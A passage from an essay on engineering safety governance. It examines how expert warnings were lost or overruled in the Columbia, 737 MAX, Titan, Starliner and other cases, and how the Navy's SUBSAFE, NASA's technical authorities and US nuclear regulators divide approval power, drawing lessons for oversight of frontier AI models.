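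On 16 January 2003, a large piece of foam hit Columbia's left wing about 82 seconds after launch. Analysts spotted it on film the next day. Columbia was due to stay in orbit for about two more weeks, so NASA had much longer to investigate than Thiokol's engineers had. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision-making during the flight* describes day by day how NASA used that time.

A team of engineers from NASA and its contractors estimated the damage with a program called Crater. Crater was meant for debris of about three cubic inches, but the foam was about 400 times as big. The Boeing engineer who ran the program had used it only twice before. Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the heat-resistant tiles, but the team discounted this, partly because the program usually overestimated damage. The danger also depended on exactly where the foam had struck, which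 the launch cameras had not shown. The engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing.

Their requests went through three channels. The head of the film analysts asked a manager at Kennedy Space Center, and a contractor's manager asked the head of shuttle integration in Houston. Rodney Rocha, who co-chaired the damage team, e-mailed his own engineering managers and asked whether they could "petition (beg)" for outside help. The Kennedy manager and the head of shuttle integration each contacted the Defense Department, which began to prepare.

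Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, stopped the preparations on 22 January, about 90 minutes after the call from Kennedy. She had asked several managers, but not the engineers studying the damage, whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures. None of the managers knew of one. Ham also worried that turning the shuttle to face the cameras would interrupt its science experiments, and according to notes from the time, she thought NASA could do nothing about any damage it found. Managers doubted that the pictures would be sharp enough, but nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know how sharp they would be.

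Ham later said that no formal request for pictures had reached her and that she had accepted the engineers' analysis (Spaceflight Now, *Ham overcome by emotion when describing anguish*, 2003). The first point is plausible, because Rocha had sent his request through the engineering department rather than to her team. But it is a weak defence, because she had looked for the source of the requests and did not ask the people most likely to have made them.

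The engineers now heard that they would get pictures only if they had a "mandatory need". Most of them could not tell the board what that meant. Rocha drafted an e-mail calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", but he did not send it because he did not want to jump the chain of command. His team considered adding a slide about the pictures to its final presentation but decided against it.

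On 24 January the team presented its results. The engineers stressed how uncertain the analysis was but concluded that it did not show a threat to the flight. A manager briefly summarised this for Ham's team, and the official minutes left the discussion out. Three days later Rocha and several colleagues told a manager that they agreed there was no safety issue, although most of the engineers still wanted the pictures. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

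Columbia's managers refused the engineers' request for pictures, then accepted their mistaken finding that the landing would be safe. Having officially reached that conclusion, the engineers would have had no reason to use a veto over the landing. They needed an approval rule that would have made the mission wait or change its plans until they had the pictures.

NASA's safety staff attended the meetings but raised few questions. The agency's top safety official, Bryan O'Connor, heard about a possible request for pictures and deferred to the shuttle managers. On 29 January another senior official accepted an offer of military pictures, but only if taking them did not interfere with the mission, and nobody took any.

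The journalist Tim Furniss, reporting on the board chairman's testimony to Congress, wrote that nobody knew whether pictures would have changed the outcome for the crew. That uncertainty did not affect the board's objection to letting the shuttle programme control its own requirements and waivers.

### The 737 MAX and a regulator that overruled its own staff

Unlike Thiokol's engineers and Rocha's team, who were advising managers, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a public authority, had binding power over the Boeing 737 MAX. An airliner cannot enter service in the United States until the FAA has certified its design. The FAA certified the MAX, which began flying passengers in 2017. One MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total, after flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down.

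The FAA leaves much of the checking to manufacturers. Under an Organization Designation Authorization, some Boeing employees decide on the FAA's behalf whether Boeing's designs meet FAA rules. The FAA has good reason to delegate, because it has too few engineers to examine every part and Boeing's engineers know the aircraft best. But Boeing pays the employees who make these decisions, and a strict finding can delay their colleagues' work.

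After an 18-month congressional investigation, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) criticised both this delegation and the FAA's own managers. The managers had overruled the agency's technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reported that the experts had considered certain designs unsafe and in breach of FAA regulations. One dispute was about whether fragments of a broken engine could cut the MAX's rudder cable, and another was about lightning protection on Boeing's 787.

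Neither dispute involved MCAS, so these overrulings did not cause the crashes. Boeing assumed that pilots who had never heard of MCAS could cope if it malfunctioned. Some Boeing employees raised concerns, which the company dismissed or did not properly address, according to AirInsight (2020). The House Transportation Committee found that Boeing also withheld crucial information about MCAS from the FAA, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. FAA specialists could hardly object to features they did not know about, so their managers had no objections to overrule.

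WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* noted that Democratic staff produced the report, so it deserves some caution. Its evidence that experts were overruled still matters for AI, because laws usually give the power to approve or forbid to an agency, whose leaders can then use it against their own experts' advice. The US Atomic Energy Commission did this in 1956, when it allowed a company to build the Fermi reactor despite its advisers' doubts. If Congress gave an agency a veto over frontier models, the director might approve a model even though the agency's specialists found the testing inadequate. The law would have to specify whose finding counts, or at least require the director to publish the disagreement.

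The FAA still delegates authority to Boeing, but under tighter rules. A December 2020 law requires the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and forbids companies to interfere with those employees' work. In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authority for three years. That September it let Boeing resume issuing final safety certificates for some newly built 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. The FAA had issued all of these certificates itself since 2019 for the MAX and 2022 for the 787.

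### Titan and the dismissed director

No regulator had approved the submersible Titan. It imploded on 18 June 2023 on its way down to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people aboard. One of them was the pilot, Stockton Rush, who was also chief executive of OceanGate, the company that built the submersible.

David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, had raised concerns about Titan's carbon-fibre hull years before the submersible imploded, as 6abc's *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight* recounted. According to Michigan Public (2025), he testified that the company fired him after he took his concerns to Rush. OceanGate later replaced the hull he had criticised with another carbon-fibre hull, which was the one that failed. His warning was therefore more about the material and how the company checked it than about the particular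 hull that imploded.

Rush also controlled Titan's monitoring system, which was supposed to warn of a failing hull. According to The Jerusalem Post, he set every alert threshold himself and refused to install an audible alarm. An independent reviewer who relied on the system's alerts would therefore have depended on Rush's judgment of when the hull was in danger.

The US Coast Guard published its findings in August 2025. A mission director had authority over each dive on paper, but according to a passage quoted in The Washington Times (2025), OceanGate's leaders let money problems, customers' expectations and operational demands come first. The company also used firings of senior staff and the threat of firing to stop people from raising safety concerns, WKOA reported. This supports Lochridge's account, which would otherwise rest mostly on his own word. The Coast Guard called the deaths preventable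 and made 17 recommendations, aimed largely at stronger government oversight (*Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible*, 2025).

The Titan case counts against Wang's principle that whoever bears the consequences should have the final say. Rush risked his own life on the hull, and this did not make him careful. People who believe in a product may be willing to share its risks, so a developer's confidence in its own model is poor evidence that the model is safe.

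### Which powers might have helped

In these cases, the useful power depended on where the advice had failed.

| What happened | How the advice failed | What might have helped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thiokol's managers withdrew the 53-degree limit | Overruled | A veto held by the engineers, not by managers who needed NASA's business |
| Aldrich, Moore and Thomas never heard of the limit | Never delivered | A rule that the launch director must see every objection, including withdrawn ones |
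| Ham cancelled the pictures without consulting the damage team | Partly undelivered, partly unsought | A right to demand evidence before giving a finding |
| FAA managers rejected their specialists' findings on Boeing designs | Overruled | Binding findings by specialists, or published reasons for each override |
| The FAA did not learn crucial facts about MCAS | Never sought | Full access to the design and penalties for hiding changes |
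| OceanGate fired Lochridge | Overruled, then silenced | Approval by an outside body that Rush could not dismiss |

A veto alone would have solved few of these problems. Thiokol's engineers had the clearest warning and a customer that said it would respect a "no", but even they would have needed protection from their own managers to use a veto. A rule requiring experts' approval before launch would have done more, because the launch would also have been held up if their advice never arrived. However, the FAA had an approval rule and still missed the problem with MCAS.

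### Why accidents can't tell us how often the experts are right

All four inquiries followed fatal accidents, so they are good evidence of how organisations lose or reject advice, but they can't reliably show how often that advice should be followed.

As an invented example, suppose an agency makes 1,000 launches, its engineers object to 100 of them, and managers overrule every objection. If 2 per cent of those 100 launches end in disaster, against 0.1 per cent of the others, the agency would have about three disasters, about two of them after an overruled objection. Someone who read only the accident reports might conclude that overruling engineers usually leads to disaster, but 98 of the 100 launches made over an objection would have ended safely.

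It might still have been right to heed every objection. That would have caused 98 needless delays and prevented two disasters, which is worthwhile if a disaster is more than 49 times as bad as a delay. When Thiokol first raised the cold with NASA, it suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon, and a few hours' delay matters very little compared with seven lives. Waiting until April would have been much worse than waiting a few hours.

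We also can't tell from the accident reports whether the engineers had any special insight. If they had objected to 700 of the 1,000 launches, about two in three disasters would follow an objection even if they had picked the launches at random. To judge how well objections predict disasters, we need to know how often engineers object before flights that end well, and accident investigators have little reason to count those objections.

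Accident investigations usually miss the overruled warnings that did not lead to accidents. One such warning came on the morning of Challenger's last launch, after thick ice had formed on the launch tower overnight. Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, could not predict where the ice would go when the engines lit, and its representatives told NASA they could not assure that it was safe to fly. NASA's managers did not take this as a recommendation against launching, and they went ahead. The commission found Rockwell's position ambiguous and NASA's decision questionable, but it also found that the ice had not caused the accident. Another contractor had raised doubts about the O-rings within about twelve hours of Rockwell's warning, and we mainly remember that contractor because its fears came true. If the O-rings had held, few people would have heard of either warning. In 2006, NASA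 flew another shuttle over the objections of its chief engineer and its safety chief. The flight was safe, so no accident board had to examine the decision.

Hindsight affects the testimony as well. William Lucas, the director of the Marshall center, told the commission after seven people had died that he would have objected to the launch had he known how strongly Thiokol's engineers opposed it. Hardy testified that the argument on the telephone that night was similar to discussions before many earlier flights. If so, pressure on engineers and a demand for proof of danger may have been common before flights that ended safely, and we should be careful about treating them as signs of a coming disaster. The Columbia board heard from an expert on hindsight bias.

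A safe outcome doesn't show that an objection was mistaken. If an engineer correctly warns of a 2 per cent chance of disaster, about 49 flights in 50 will still land safely. Objections about missing evidence are easier to judge fairly, because we can check them against what people knew at the time. Thiokol's engineers said that NASA had never flown the boosters with O-rings colder than 53°F, which would have been true even if Challenger had landed safely.

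## How the US Navy and NASA separated technical authority from programme management

We can compare what happened before and after a few organisations gave their experts more power, which is useful because accident reports don't show how often experts are right. The US Navy gave its experts more power in 1963, after losing a submarine, and NASA did so after losing the space shuttle Columbia. Both moved control of technical requirements from the managers responsible for cost and schedule to engineers with "technical authority".

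### The loss of the Thresher

On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the north-eastern United States, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy never established the exact cause. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that the Navy thinks a pipe joint failed and seawater flooded the engine room. In this account, spray shorted the electrical equipment, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. Compressed air should then have blown the water out of the ballast tanks, but ice probably blocked the air pipes.

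The submarine Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to sea pressure. During its last shipyard stay, inspectors checked 145 of them with a new ultrasonic test and found that about 14 per cent were substandard. If the other joints were similar, Thresher went to sea with more than 400 substandard joints. The inspectors could use the test only if it did not delay the ship, so the schedule determined how many joints they checked, even though the test was finding bad ones.

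In June 1963 the Navy created the Submarine Safety Program, known as SUBSAFE. It covers only the parts that keep water out of a submarine or let it recover from flooding. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. SUBSAFE's engineers do not have to judge whether a submarine will perform well militarily, which makes it easier to justify giving them binding power.

### What a submarine needs before it can dive

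Sullivan, whose own office had the final say on SUBSAFE's technical requirements, described how the Navy divided the work in 2003.

| Who | Power | Limit on that power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programme manager | Runs the project, including its cost and schedule, and assembles the evidence | Cannot waive a safety requirement |
| Technical authority | Sets the requirements and decides whether to allow a departure from them | Does not run the project |
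| Submarine Safety and Quality Assurance Office | Audits whether the work met the requirements | Does not own the technical requirements |
| Certifying official | Authorises sea trials | Must confirm that the others agree and that they have resolved any dissent |

First, the contract tells the shipyard which requirements apply. As workers build or repair the submarine, they record their work on signed weld forms, test sheets and similar documents. The Navy calls these records "objective quality evidence" and will not certify the work without them, however well it was done. The contractor and a government supervisor then state formally that the work complies, and auditors check a sample of the records and the installed equipment.

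Once the technical authority and the safety office have approved the documents, the programme manager presents them to the certifying official with representatives of both offices in the room. Any of them can stop the process until someone resolves the problem. The submarine then goes on sea trials, and the Navy reviews it again before allowing unrestricted use. A shipyard that later opens a certified system has to produce new signed records for that work.

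Under these rules, Tuesday's launch team could not decide for itself that the missing tests were a small gap. It would have to request a waiver from whoever owned the requirement. An auditor would also notice that the company had no record of testing the model without its refusals.

The Navy grants waivers but treats them as exceptions. NASA's study of the submarine programme (NASA, 2002) listed the rarity of waivers among the programme's main strengths. The study is dated less than four weeks before Columbia's last launch, so NASA had a detailed description of the Navy's system but hardly any time to copy it.

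The Navy does not keep technical findings entirely separate from other decisions. Its technical authority accepts some risk, because an engineer who approves a departure from a requirement must judge the resulting danger acceptable. The programme managers for new submarines also report to the executive who certifies those submarines, so the final signature stays with the people building them. The engineers are independent because that executive needs their agreement.

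### How much of the Navy's record SUBSAFE explains

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines for reasons other than combat, an average of one every three years. In the next 40 years it lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. Scorpion did not have SUBSAFE certification, so Sullivan could say that the Navy had never lost a certified submarine.

These figures make the change look larger than it was. Most of the 16 losses came before 1946, when submarines were far more primitive. Between 1946 and 1963 the Navy lost three: Cochino after battery explosions and fire, Stickleback after a collision, and Thresher. At that rate it would have lost about seven more by 2003, so losing one is still a big improvement. But only Thresher clearly sank from the kind of failure SUBSAFE is meant to prevent, and we can't estimate a rate from a single accident.

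Scorpion is also of little use as a comparison case. It was the only submarine the Navy lost after 1963, and it lacked SUBSAFE certification, but Sullivan said the evidence pointed to causes that SUBSAFE would not have addressed.

The Navy also used the findings of the Thresher inquiry to write new design rules, and later submarines had better materials and better systems for surfacing in an emergency. We can't separate the effect of those improvements from the effect of deciding who could waive a requirement. The timing also makes it harder to credit the division of powers. The audits began in 1963, but the Navy didn't set up the independent safety and quality office until September 1985, and no certified submarine sank in the 22 years between.

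There were good reasons for creating the office, because reviews in the mid-1980s had found that people were treating the standards as goals and that past success had made them complacent. SUBSAFE had existed for more than 20 years by then, so binding requirements had not prevented complacency, but the auditors noticed it before another submarine sank.

Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion, had no separate safety office. By 2003 it had run its reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without an accident, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. Its critical decisions needed the agreement of the relevant technical managers as well as the programme manager, according to a follow-up study by NASA (2003). Its director serves for at least eight years, so a manager with a deadline can't simply wait for a more agreeable one. The two Navy programmes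 are therefore better evidence for requiring engineers' agreement than for any particular organisation chart.

The Columbia board also cited the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently checks rockets for the US Air Force and sends a formal letter when one is ready. The launches it checked had a failure rate of 2.9 per cent, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial launches. The board credited Aerospace with greatly reducing engineering errors. That may be right, but the Air Force and commercial customers could have been flying rockets of different ages and designs, so the whole gap can't be attributed to Aerospace's checks.

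### Thirty-two years of false steel tests

Certification depends on honest records. For 32 years Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, falsified test results for steel castings that shipbuilders used in submarine hulls. She changed the results for more than 240 productions of steel, about half of what the foundry made for the Navy, and the castings went into 30 submarines (Department of Justice, *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing*, 2022).

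In 2017 a laboratory employee discovered altered test cards. Until then the paperwork showed that the steel had passed. An auditor who only checks that every casting has a signed test card will not catch this kind of fraud, even with the power to stop a submarine, so someone has to retest some of the steel. The Navy later spent nearly $14 million and 50,000 engineering hours assessing the parts, and it has to keep monitoring some of them.

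None of the 30 submarines sank, which suggests that their designs had enough margin to tolerate some weak steel. But Sullivan's unbroken record therefore included submarines whose certificates relied on false evidence. An AI reviewer who reads only a company's summary of its test results is in the same position as the Navy's auditors were, so reviewers should be able to repeat a sample of the tests.

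### NASA's first attempt and recommendation 7.5-1

NASA had already reorganised once, after the Challenger accident. The presidential commission recommended a safety office that would report to the Administrator, NASA's head, and have direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office in July 1986. After Columbia was lost in 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the office's head had never received that authority, and that safety staff still depended on the programmes and space centres for money. Government auditors had criticised this funding arrangement in 1990, but NASA did not change it.

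The board's recommendation 7.5-1 called for an independent Technical Engineering Authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical standards and be the only body able to waive them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

The new authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly, keep the hazard reports, analyse how hazards in different parts of the shuttle might combine, and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. The power to decide what counted as an anomaly mattered because managers had stopped treating O-ring erosion and falling foam as warnings. If somebody else has already classed a problem as routine maintenance, an engineer who can forbid a launch may never consider doing so.

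Sherwood Boehlert, who chaired the House Committee on Science, worried that NASA would repeat the mistakes of 1986. At the committee's hearing on *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (House Committee on Science, 2003), he complained that NASA was advertising changes to its safety organisation that did not seem to address the problems the board had found.

### From warrant holders to three technical authorities

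NASA first responded to the recommendation by creating the Independent Technical Authority, which was in place by 2005 and used a system of warrants borrowed from the Navy. NASA's chief engineer held the authority and delegated parts of it to named specialists, each responsible for a system or a technical discipline. Only these specialists could approve departures from the requirements in their field.

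The arrangement followed the board's recommendation closely but did not suit NASA's structure. Most of NASA's engineers worked in the engineering departments of its space centres, while the warrant holders answered to the chief engineer in Washington. A warrant holder could make a binding decision about a part but relied on the centre's engineers, who had their own managers, to analyse it. The centres could also start to see technical decisions as someone else's job. Michael Griffin, who became Administrator in April 2005, wanted the centres' engineering departments to take responsibility for those decisions again.

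NASA therefore replaced the warrants with a system that runs through its ordinary management. It now has separate authorities for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health and medicine. Each has a chief at headquarters and representatives who work alongside the programmes but are funded from outside them. According to NASA slides published by the National Academies, the purpose is to ensure that nobody makes a decision in isolation or hears only one point of view.

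A programme manager needs the agreement of the relevant technical authority before accepting a remaining safety risk. If the risk is to people, NASA's rules also require the consent of those who will take it, or of someone who speaks for them. The public can't consent to the risks of a frontier model as easily as astronauts can consent to the risks of a mission, which is one reason for an elected government to decide how much danger is acceptable.

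When a manager and a technical authority at NASA disagree, either can take the dispute to the next level. It can rise through both chains of command as far as the Administrator, who makes the final decision. While the dispute is open, the manager may go ahead at risk but must inform the next level up. An engineer can also file a formal dissent, which must be answered.

The same engineer's objection is therefore close to binding on a programme manager but only advice to the Administrator. This arrangement is weaker than the board wanted in one important respect, because the Administrator is responsible for NASA's budget and schedule as well as its safety. But somebody has to settle disputes, and the Administrator is a public official Congress can question.

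### A chief engineer and a safety chief vote no

NASA tested the new system in June 2006, when it met to decide whether the shuttle Discovery was ready for STS-121, the second shuttle flight since the Columbia accident. On the first, a large piece of foam had come off the fuel tank and missed the orbiter, and NASA had since removed the foam structure it came from. Smaller foam ramps remained over the brackets that held pipes to the tank. Engineers thought foam from these ramps might hit the shuttle, and NASA classed the danger as probable and catastrophic under its own rating system.

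Christopher Scolese, the chief engineer, and Bryan O'Connor, the safety chief, voted against launching until NASA had redesigned the ramps. O'Connor had held the same job during Columbia's last flight and had deferred to the shuttle managers on the request for pictures of the wing. Griffin overruled them. Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely 13 days later.

Griffin accepted that foam might destroy the shuttle, but thought it unlikely to kill the crew. The astronauts would inspect the heat shield in orbit, and if they found serious damage they could stay on the International Space Station until another shuttle fetched them. Griffin also wanted to avoid a delay, which would crowd the remaining flights together before the shuttle's planned retirement in 2010 and put more pressure on later launches. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal because they agreed that the crew could get home.

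The disagreement was therefore mostly about whether to risk a shuttle for the sake of the schedule. Griffin had the authority to decide that, and he could do so without anyone pretending that the ramps were safe. Before the Challenger launch, by contrast, Thiokol managers who wanted to launch had reversed their engineers' recommendation against it, so the officials above them thought there was nothing to decide.

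Discovery's safe return does not prove that Griffin was right, but recording the override was useful however the flight ended. Griffin had to give his reasons while they could still be challenged, and the public knew about the disagreement before the launch. Scolese and O'Connor did not have to change their finding to let the flight go ahead, so it stayed on file as a reason to redesign the ramps, which NASA later did.

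Records like this could also fill the gap that accident investigations leave, because they would include the overruled objections that came before safe flights.

An open override still does not protect the crew if the person making it is wrong. The openness here also depended on two officials who were willing to vote against their boss, and on a boss who let them do so publicly without punishing them.

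### Starliner and the burden of proof

NASA had used its later system of technical authority for well over a decade when it launched Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams in Boeing's Starliner spacecraft on 5 June 2024. Five thrusters failed as Starliner approached the space station, and the spacecraft could no longer move forward. It docked only after four of them were working again. NASA had planned a mission of 8 to 14 days, but it kept Starliner at the station for about three months while engineers studied the thrusters, then brought it back without the astronauts. They returned in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

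The cautious side won on the most important question, and it had good reason to worry. During the empty return, a different thruster failed in the crew module. According to the investigators' report, quoted in The Space Review's *We failed them*, losing the one remaining backup would have killed anyone aboard.

The decision to launch was much worse. Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's earlier uncrewed flights, and tests before the first had shown that they might exceed their approved temperature limits. NASA accepted the risk without resolving these problems, and the investigators concluded that it had in effect mischaracterised how severe the danger was.

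The investigators also interviewed 66 people about how NASA and Boeing had made decisions. Some NASA engineers felt that they had to show the spacecraft was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. The Columbia board had criticised NASA for putting the same burden on engineers two decades earlier. One interviewee said that arguing the opposing side felt like "pushing a rock uphill", and others described yelling in meetings. Roberto (2026), who had earlier studied the Columbia disaster, highlighted the investigators' finding that leaders at NASA's commercial crew programme and Boeing had communicated "a posture of risk acceptance".

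NASA had technical authorities but not enough information. To use the right to refuse a waiver well, an engineer needs to know things such as how hot a thruster will get. The investigators partly blamed the "hands-off approach" NASA took early in the commercial crew programme, when it was buying a transport service and did not gather enough data on the spacecraft. They also blamed Boeing's weak systems engineering and a culture in which the wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts led NASA to accept more risk.

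It was also unclear who could decide. SpaceQ reported that investigators found that NASA's crew programme, its space station programme and Boeing had overlapping roles. Declaring a mishap or a close call during the flight would have clarified who was in charge, but NASA never did so. SpaceQ also reported that the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside body that advises NASA and Congress, later recommended requiring such a declaration after any anomaly that affects crew or spacecraft safety.

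The panel at first commended NASA's handling of Starliner in its annual report on 2024, according to Tribou's *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*. A year later it criticised the failure to declare a mishap. Both judgements are defensible, because NASA made a sound decision about the return through a confused process, but the change shows how easily a good outcome can hide a bad argument from outside reviewers.

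In February 2026 NASA published the investigators' report and classed the flight as a Type A mishap. This is its most serious category, but a broad one that includes any accident costing more than $2 million as well as the loss of a shuttle. The investigators acknowledged that the mission had been "ultimately successful in preserving crew safety", Michigan Public reported. Jared Isaacman, the new Administrator, said NASA had let its wish for two providers influence engineering decisions. This was easier for him to admit than it would have been for the people who had made those decisions, but engineers on the next flight can cite his admission. In its next annual report, the panel still listed technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges, according to NASA.

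### The Artemis II heat shield

Isaacman soon had a dispute of his own, over the heat shield on the Orion capsule. In 2022 the capsule had returned from Artemis I, an uncrewed flight around the Moon, with chunks missing from the shield. NASA concluded that the shield's material had not been porous enough to let hot gas escape, so pressure had built up and cracked it. Jatan's *Moon Monday #257* explained that for Artemis II, which would carry astronauts, NASA kept a nearly identical shield and changed the capsule's path through the atmosphere to limit the build-up of gas.

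Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who had worked on heat shields at NASA, thought this was unsafe and said that months of warnings to the agency's leaders had achieved nothing (AccuWeather). A critic quoted by Scientific American thought the mission would probably succeed but objected that NASA had neither changed the material nor tested the shield again without a crew. Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, had served on the independent team that reviewed the damage to the shield. In an interview reported by KEYT, he called it a "deviant heat shield" that NASA would not have chosen for its astronauts, but he thought NASA understood the problem well enough to fly.

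In January 2026 Isaacman brought Camarda and Olivas together with NASA's engineers and let two reporters attend. The meeting was unusually open, but according to Behind the Black's *Isaacman okays flying Artemis-2 manned, despite heat shield questions*, Isaacman announced at the start that NASA would fly as planned and hoped that access to the experts would ease the critics' concerns.

The meeting changed some minds outside NASA. One critic, writing at Behind the Black, had strongly opposed flying a crew but was somewhat reassured after reading what the engineers said there. They had studied the worst case, in which large pieces of the shield came away entirely. But *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*, written by a critic who attended, complained that nobody had an analysis that could predict when the material would break off. A meeting held after the decision could not supply that missing evidence.

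Artemis II launched on 1 April and returned safely. Early inspections found no unexpected damage, and Isaacman said the heat shield appeared to have done better than the one on Artemis I, though it was too soon to draw conclusions (WRTV's *After splashdown, NASA pushes back on heat shield concerns spreading online*). The shield's condition is a better test of NASA's explanation than the crew's survival. If NASA was right about the gas, the gentler path should have produced less cracking, which engineers can check.

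### Britain's Nimrod review

Britain moved authority further from the programme after a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had been a paperwork exercise by people who assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe. BAE Systems had prepared it for the Ministry of Defence and left many hazards unresolved. QinetiQ, which was supposed to give independent advice, supported the work without properly checking it. Haddon-Cave recommended an independent regulator, and in 2010 the ministry created the Military Aviation Authority to set and enforce airworthiness rules for all the armed forces. Named senior officers, rather than the regulator, remain personally responsible for accepting risks to life. Guidance from the UK Ministry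 of Defence (2024) for its equipment projects also requires the person responsible for safety to be independent of the leader delivering the project. But the Military Aviation Authority is still part of the ministry that buys and flies the aircraft, and QinetiQ's failure shows that even a reviewer from another organisation may miss problems if it doesn't read the evidence.

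## Nuclear regulators and their expert advisers

At NASA and Britain's Ministry of Defence, the official who settles a safety dispute works for the organisation that wants the equipment. American nuclear power has a stricter arrangement, in which a company needs a licence from a separate government agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to build or run a reactor. Two other expert bodies can only advise. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards advises the NRC, and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) advises the Department of Energy on the sites where it makes and maintains nuclear weapons.

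| Body | Who decides | What happens if the decision-maker disagrees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Its own five commissioners | A company that disagrees can go to court but can't build |
| Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | The NRC's commissioners | They can issue the licence anyway, but the committee's letter is public |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | The Secretary of Energy | The Secretary can reject the recommendation, but must answer in writing |

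### How a reactor gets its licence

Under the procedure the NRC has used for decades, an applicant submits a safety analysis covering the design, the site and the accidents the reactor should withstand. NRC engineers check it, repeat some of the calculations, question the applicant and write up their conclusions. The advisory committee also studies the application and sends the commissioners a letter. People with a stake, such as neighbours of the site, can challenge the application before a licensing board, usually made up of a lawyer and two technical experts. The losing side can appeal to the commissioners and then to a federal court. The court checks that the NRC followed the law and gave its reasons, but rarely questions its engineering judgments.

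The law requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety and leaves the NRC to decide what that means. Its commissioners, appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate, approve the rules that define adequate protection, and its staff judge whether a design meets them. The company keeps design authority, but public officials control both technical review and risk acceptance.

Reactor companies pay for the hours that NRC staff spend reviewing their applications, but unlike NASA's shuttle programme, they can't choose to buy less safety review.

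A regulator with binding power can still miss a warning. In March 1979 an NRC-licensed reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, had spent more than a year trying to interest his superiors in a similar malfunction at a plant in Ohio. He reached two of the commissioners six days before the accident.

### Fermi 1: a permit against the advisers' doubts

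The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which regulated reactors before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) existed, created the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards in 1953, according to the foreword to the committee's collected reports. The AEC was also supposed to promote nuclear power. The two jobs conflicted in 1956 over Fermi 1, a reactor that a group of companies led by Detroit Edison wanted to build on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from Detroit.

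Fermi 1 was a breeder reactor, designed to produce more fuel than it used, with liquid sodium instead of water as its coolant. Private companies would pay its estimated cost of $42 million, with $4.45 million of research support from the AEC, according to What is Nuclear's *Fermi 1 breeder reactor booklet from 1960* (2024). The AEC badly wanted private companies to invest in reactors, so it had a strong reason to approve the reactor.

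In June 1956 the advisory committee told the AEC that there wasn't enough information to be sure Fermi 1 could run at that site without danger to the public. An accident in Idaho the previous November had worried the committee. A small experimental breeder had partly melted during a test, and nobody yet fully understood why its power had risen so fast. A breeder's fuel is very concentrated, and if it melted and ran together, the chain reaction might speed up enough to burst the reactor and perhaps the building around it. The committee recommended more experiments and doubted that the company could get the answers on its planned schedule.

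The AEC did not publish this letter. One of its commissioners, Thomas Murray, told Congress about the advisory committee's doubts, but the AEC would show the letter to the responsible congressional committee only in confidence. On 4 August it issued a construction permit over Murray's dissent. The company could build the reactor but would have to answer the safety questions before running it. A group of labour unions, including the United Auto Workers, challenged the permit.

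Congress responded in 1957 by writing the advisory committee into law. The committee now had to review every application for a power or test reactor, and the AEC had to make the committee's reports public. By 5 November that year, the committee was reporting under the amended law on a test reactor near Sandusky, Ohio (Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, *National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA)*, 1957).

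An appeals court sided with the unions in 1960, but the Supreme Court reversed the decision the next year by seven votes to two. The majority held that the AEC could let a company build at its own financial risk and leave the full safety finding until the company applied to operate. Justice William Douglas, joined by Hugo Black, objected that once the company had spent its money, the AEC would find it very hard to refuse permission to operate. The same objection applies to a reviewer of AI models whose authority starts at release, after the company has paid for training.

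The committee later changed its mind about Fermi 1. In October 1962 it considered the company's application to run the reactor at very low power, up to 1 megawatt of heat, in its *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962). It then approved the reactor's operation, according to its *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969).

On 5 October 1966, as operators were raising the power, a loose piece of zirconium plate blocked the flow of sodium into part of the core, and fuel in two assemblies melted. The operators shut the reactor down, no abnormal amount of radioactivity escaped, and nobody was hurt. The reactor restarted in 1970 and closed permanently in 1972.

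This was only partly the accident the advisers had feared. The fuel melted, but it did not run together and explode. The cause was also different, since later experiments had explained the Idaho accident and shown how to prevent the rise in power. The zirconium plate was added late in the design to protect the reactor vessel if fuel melted.

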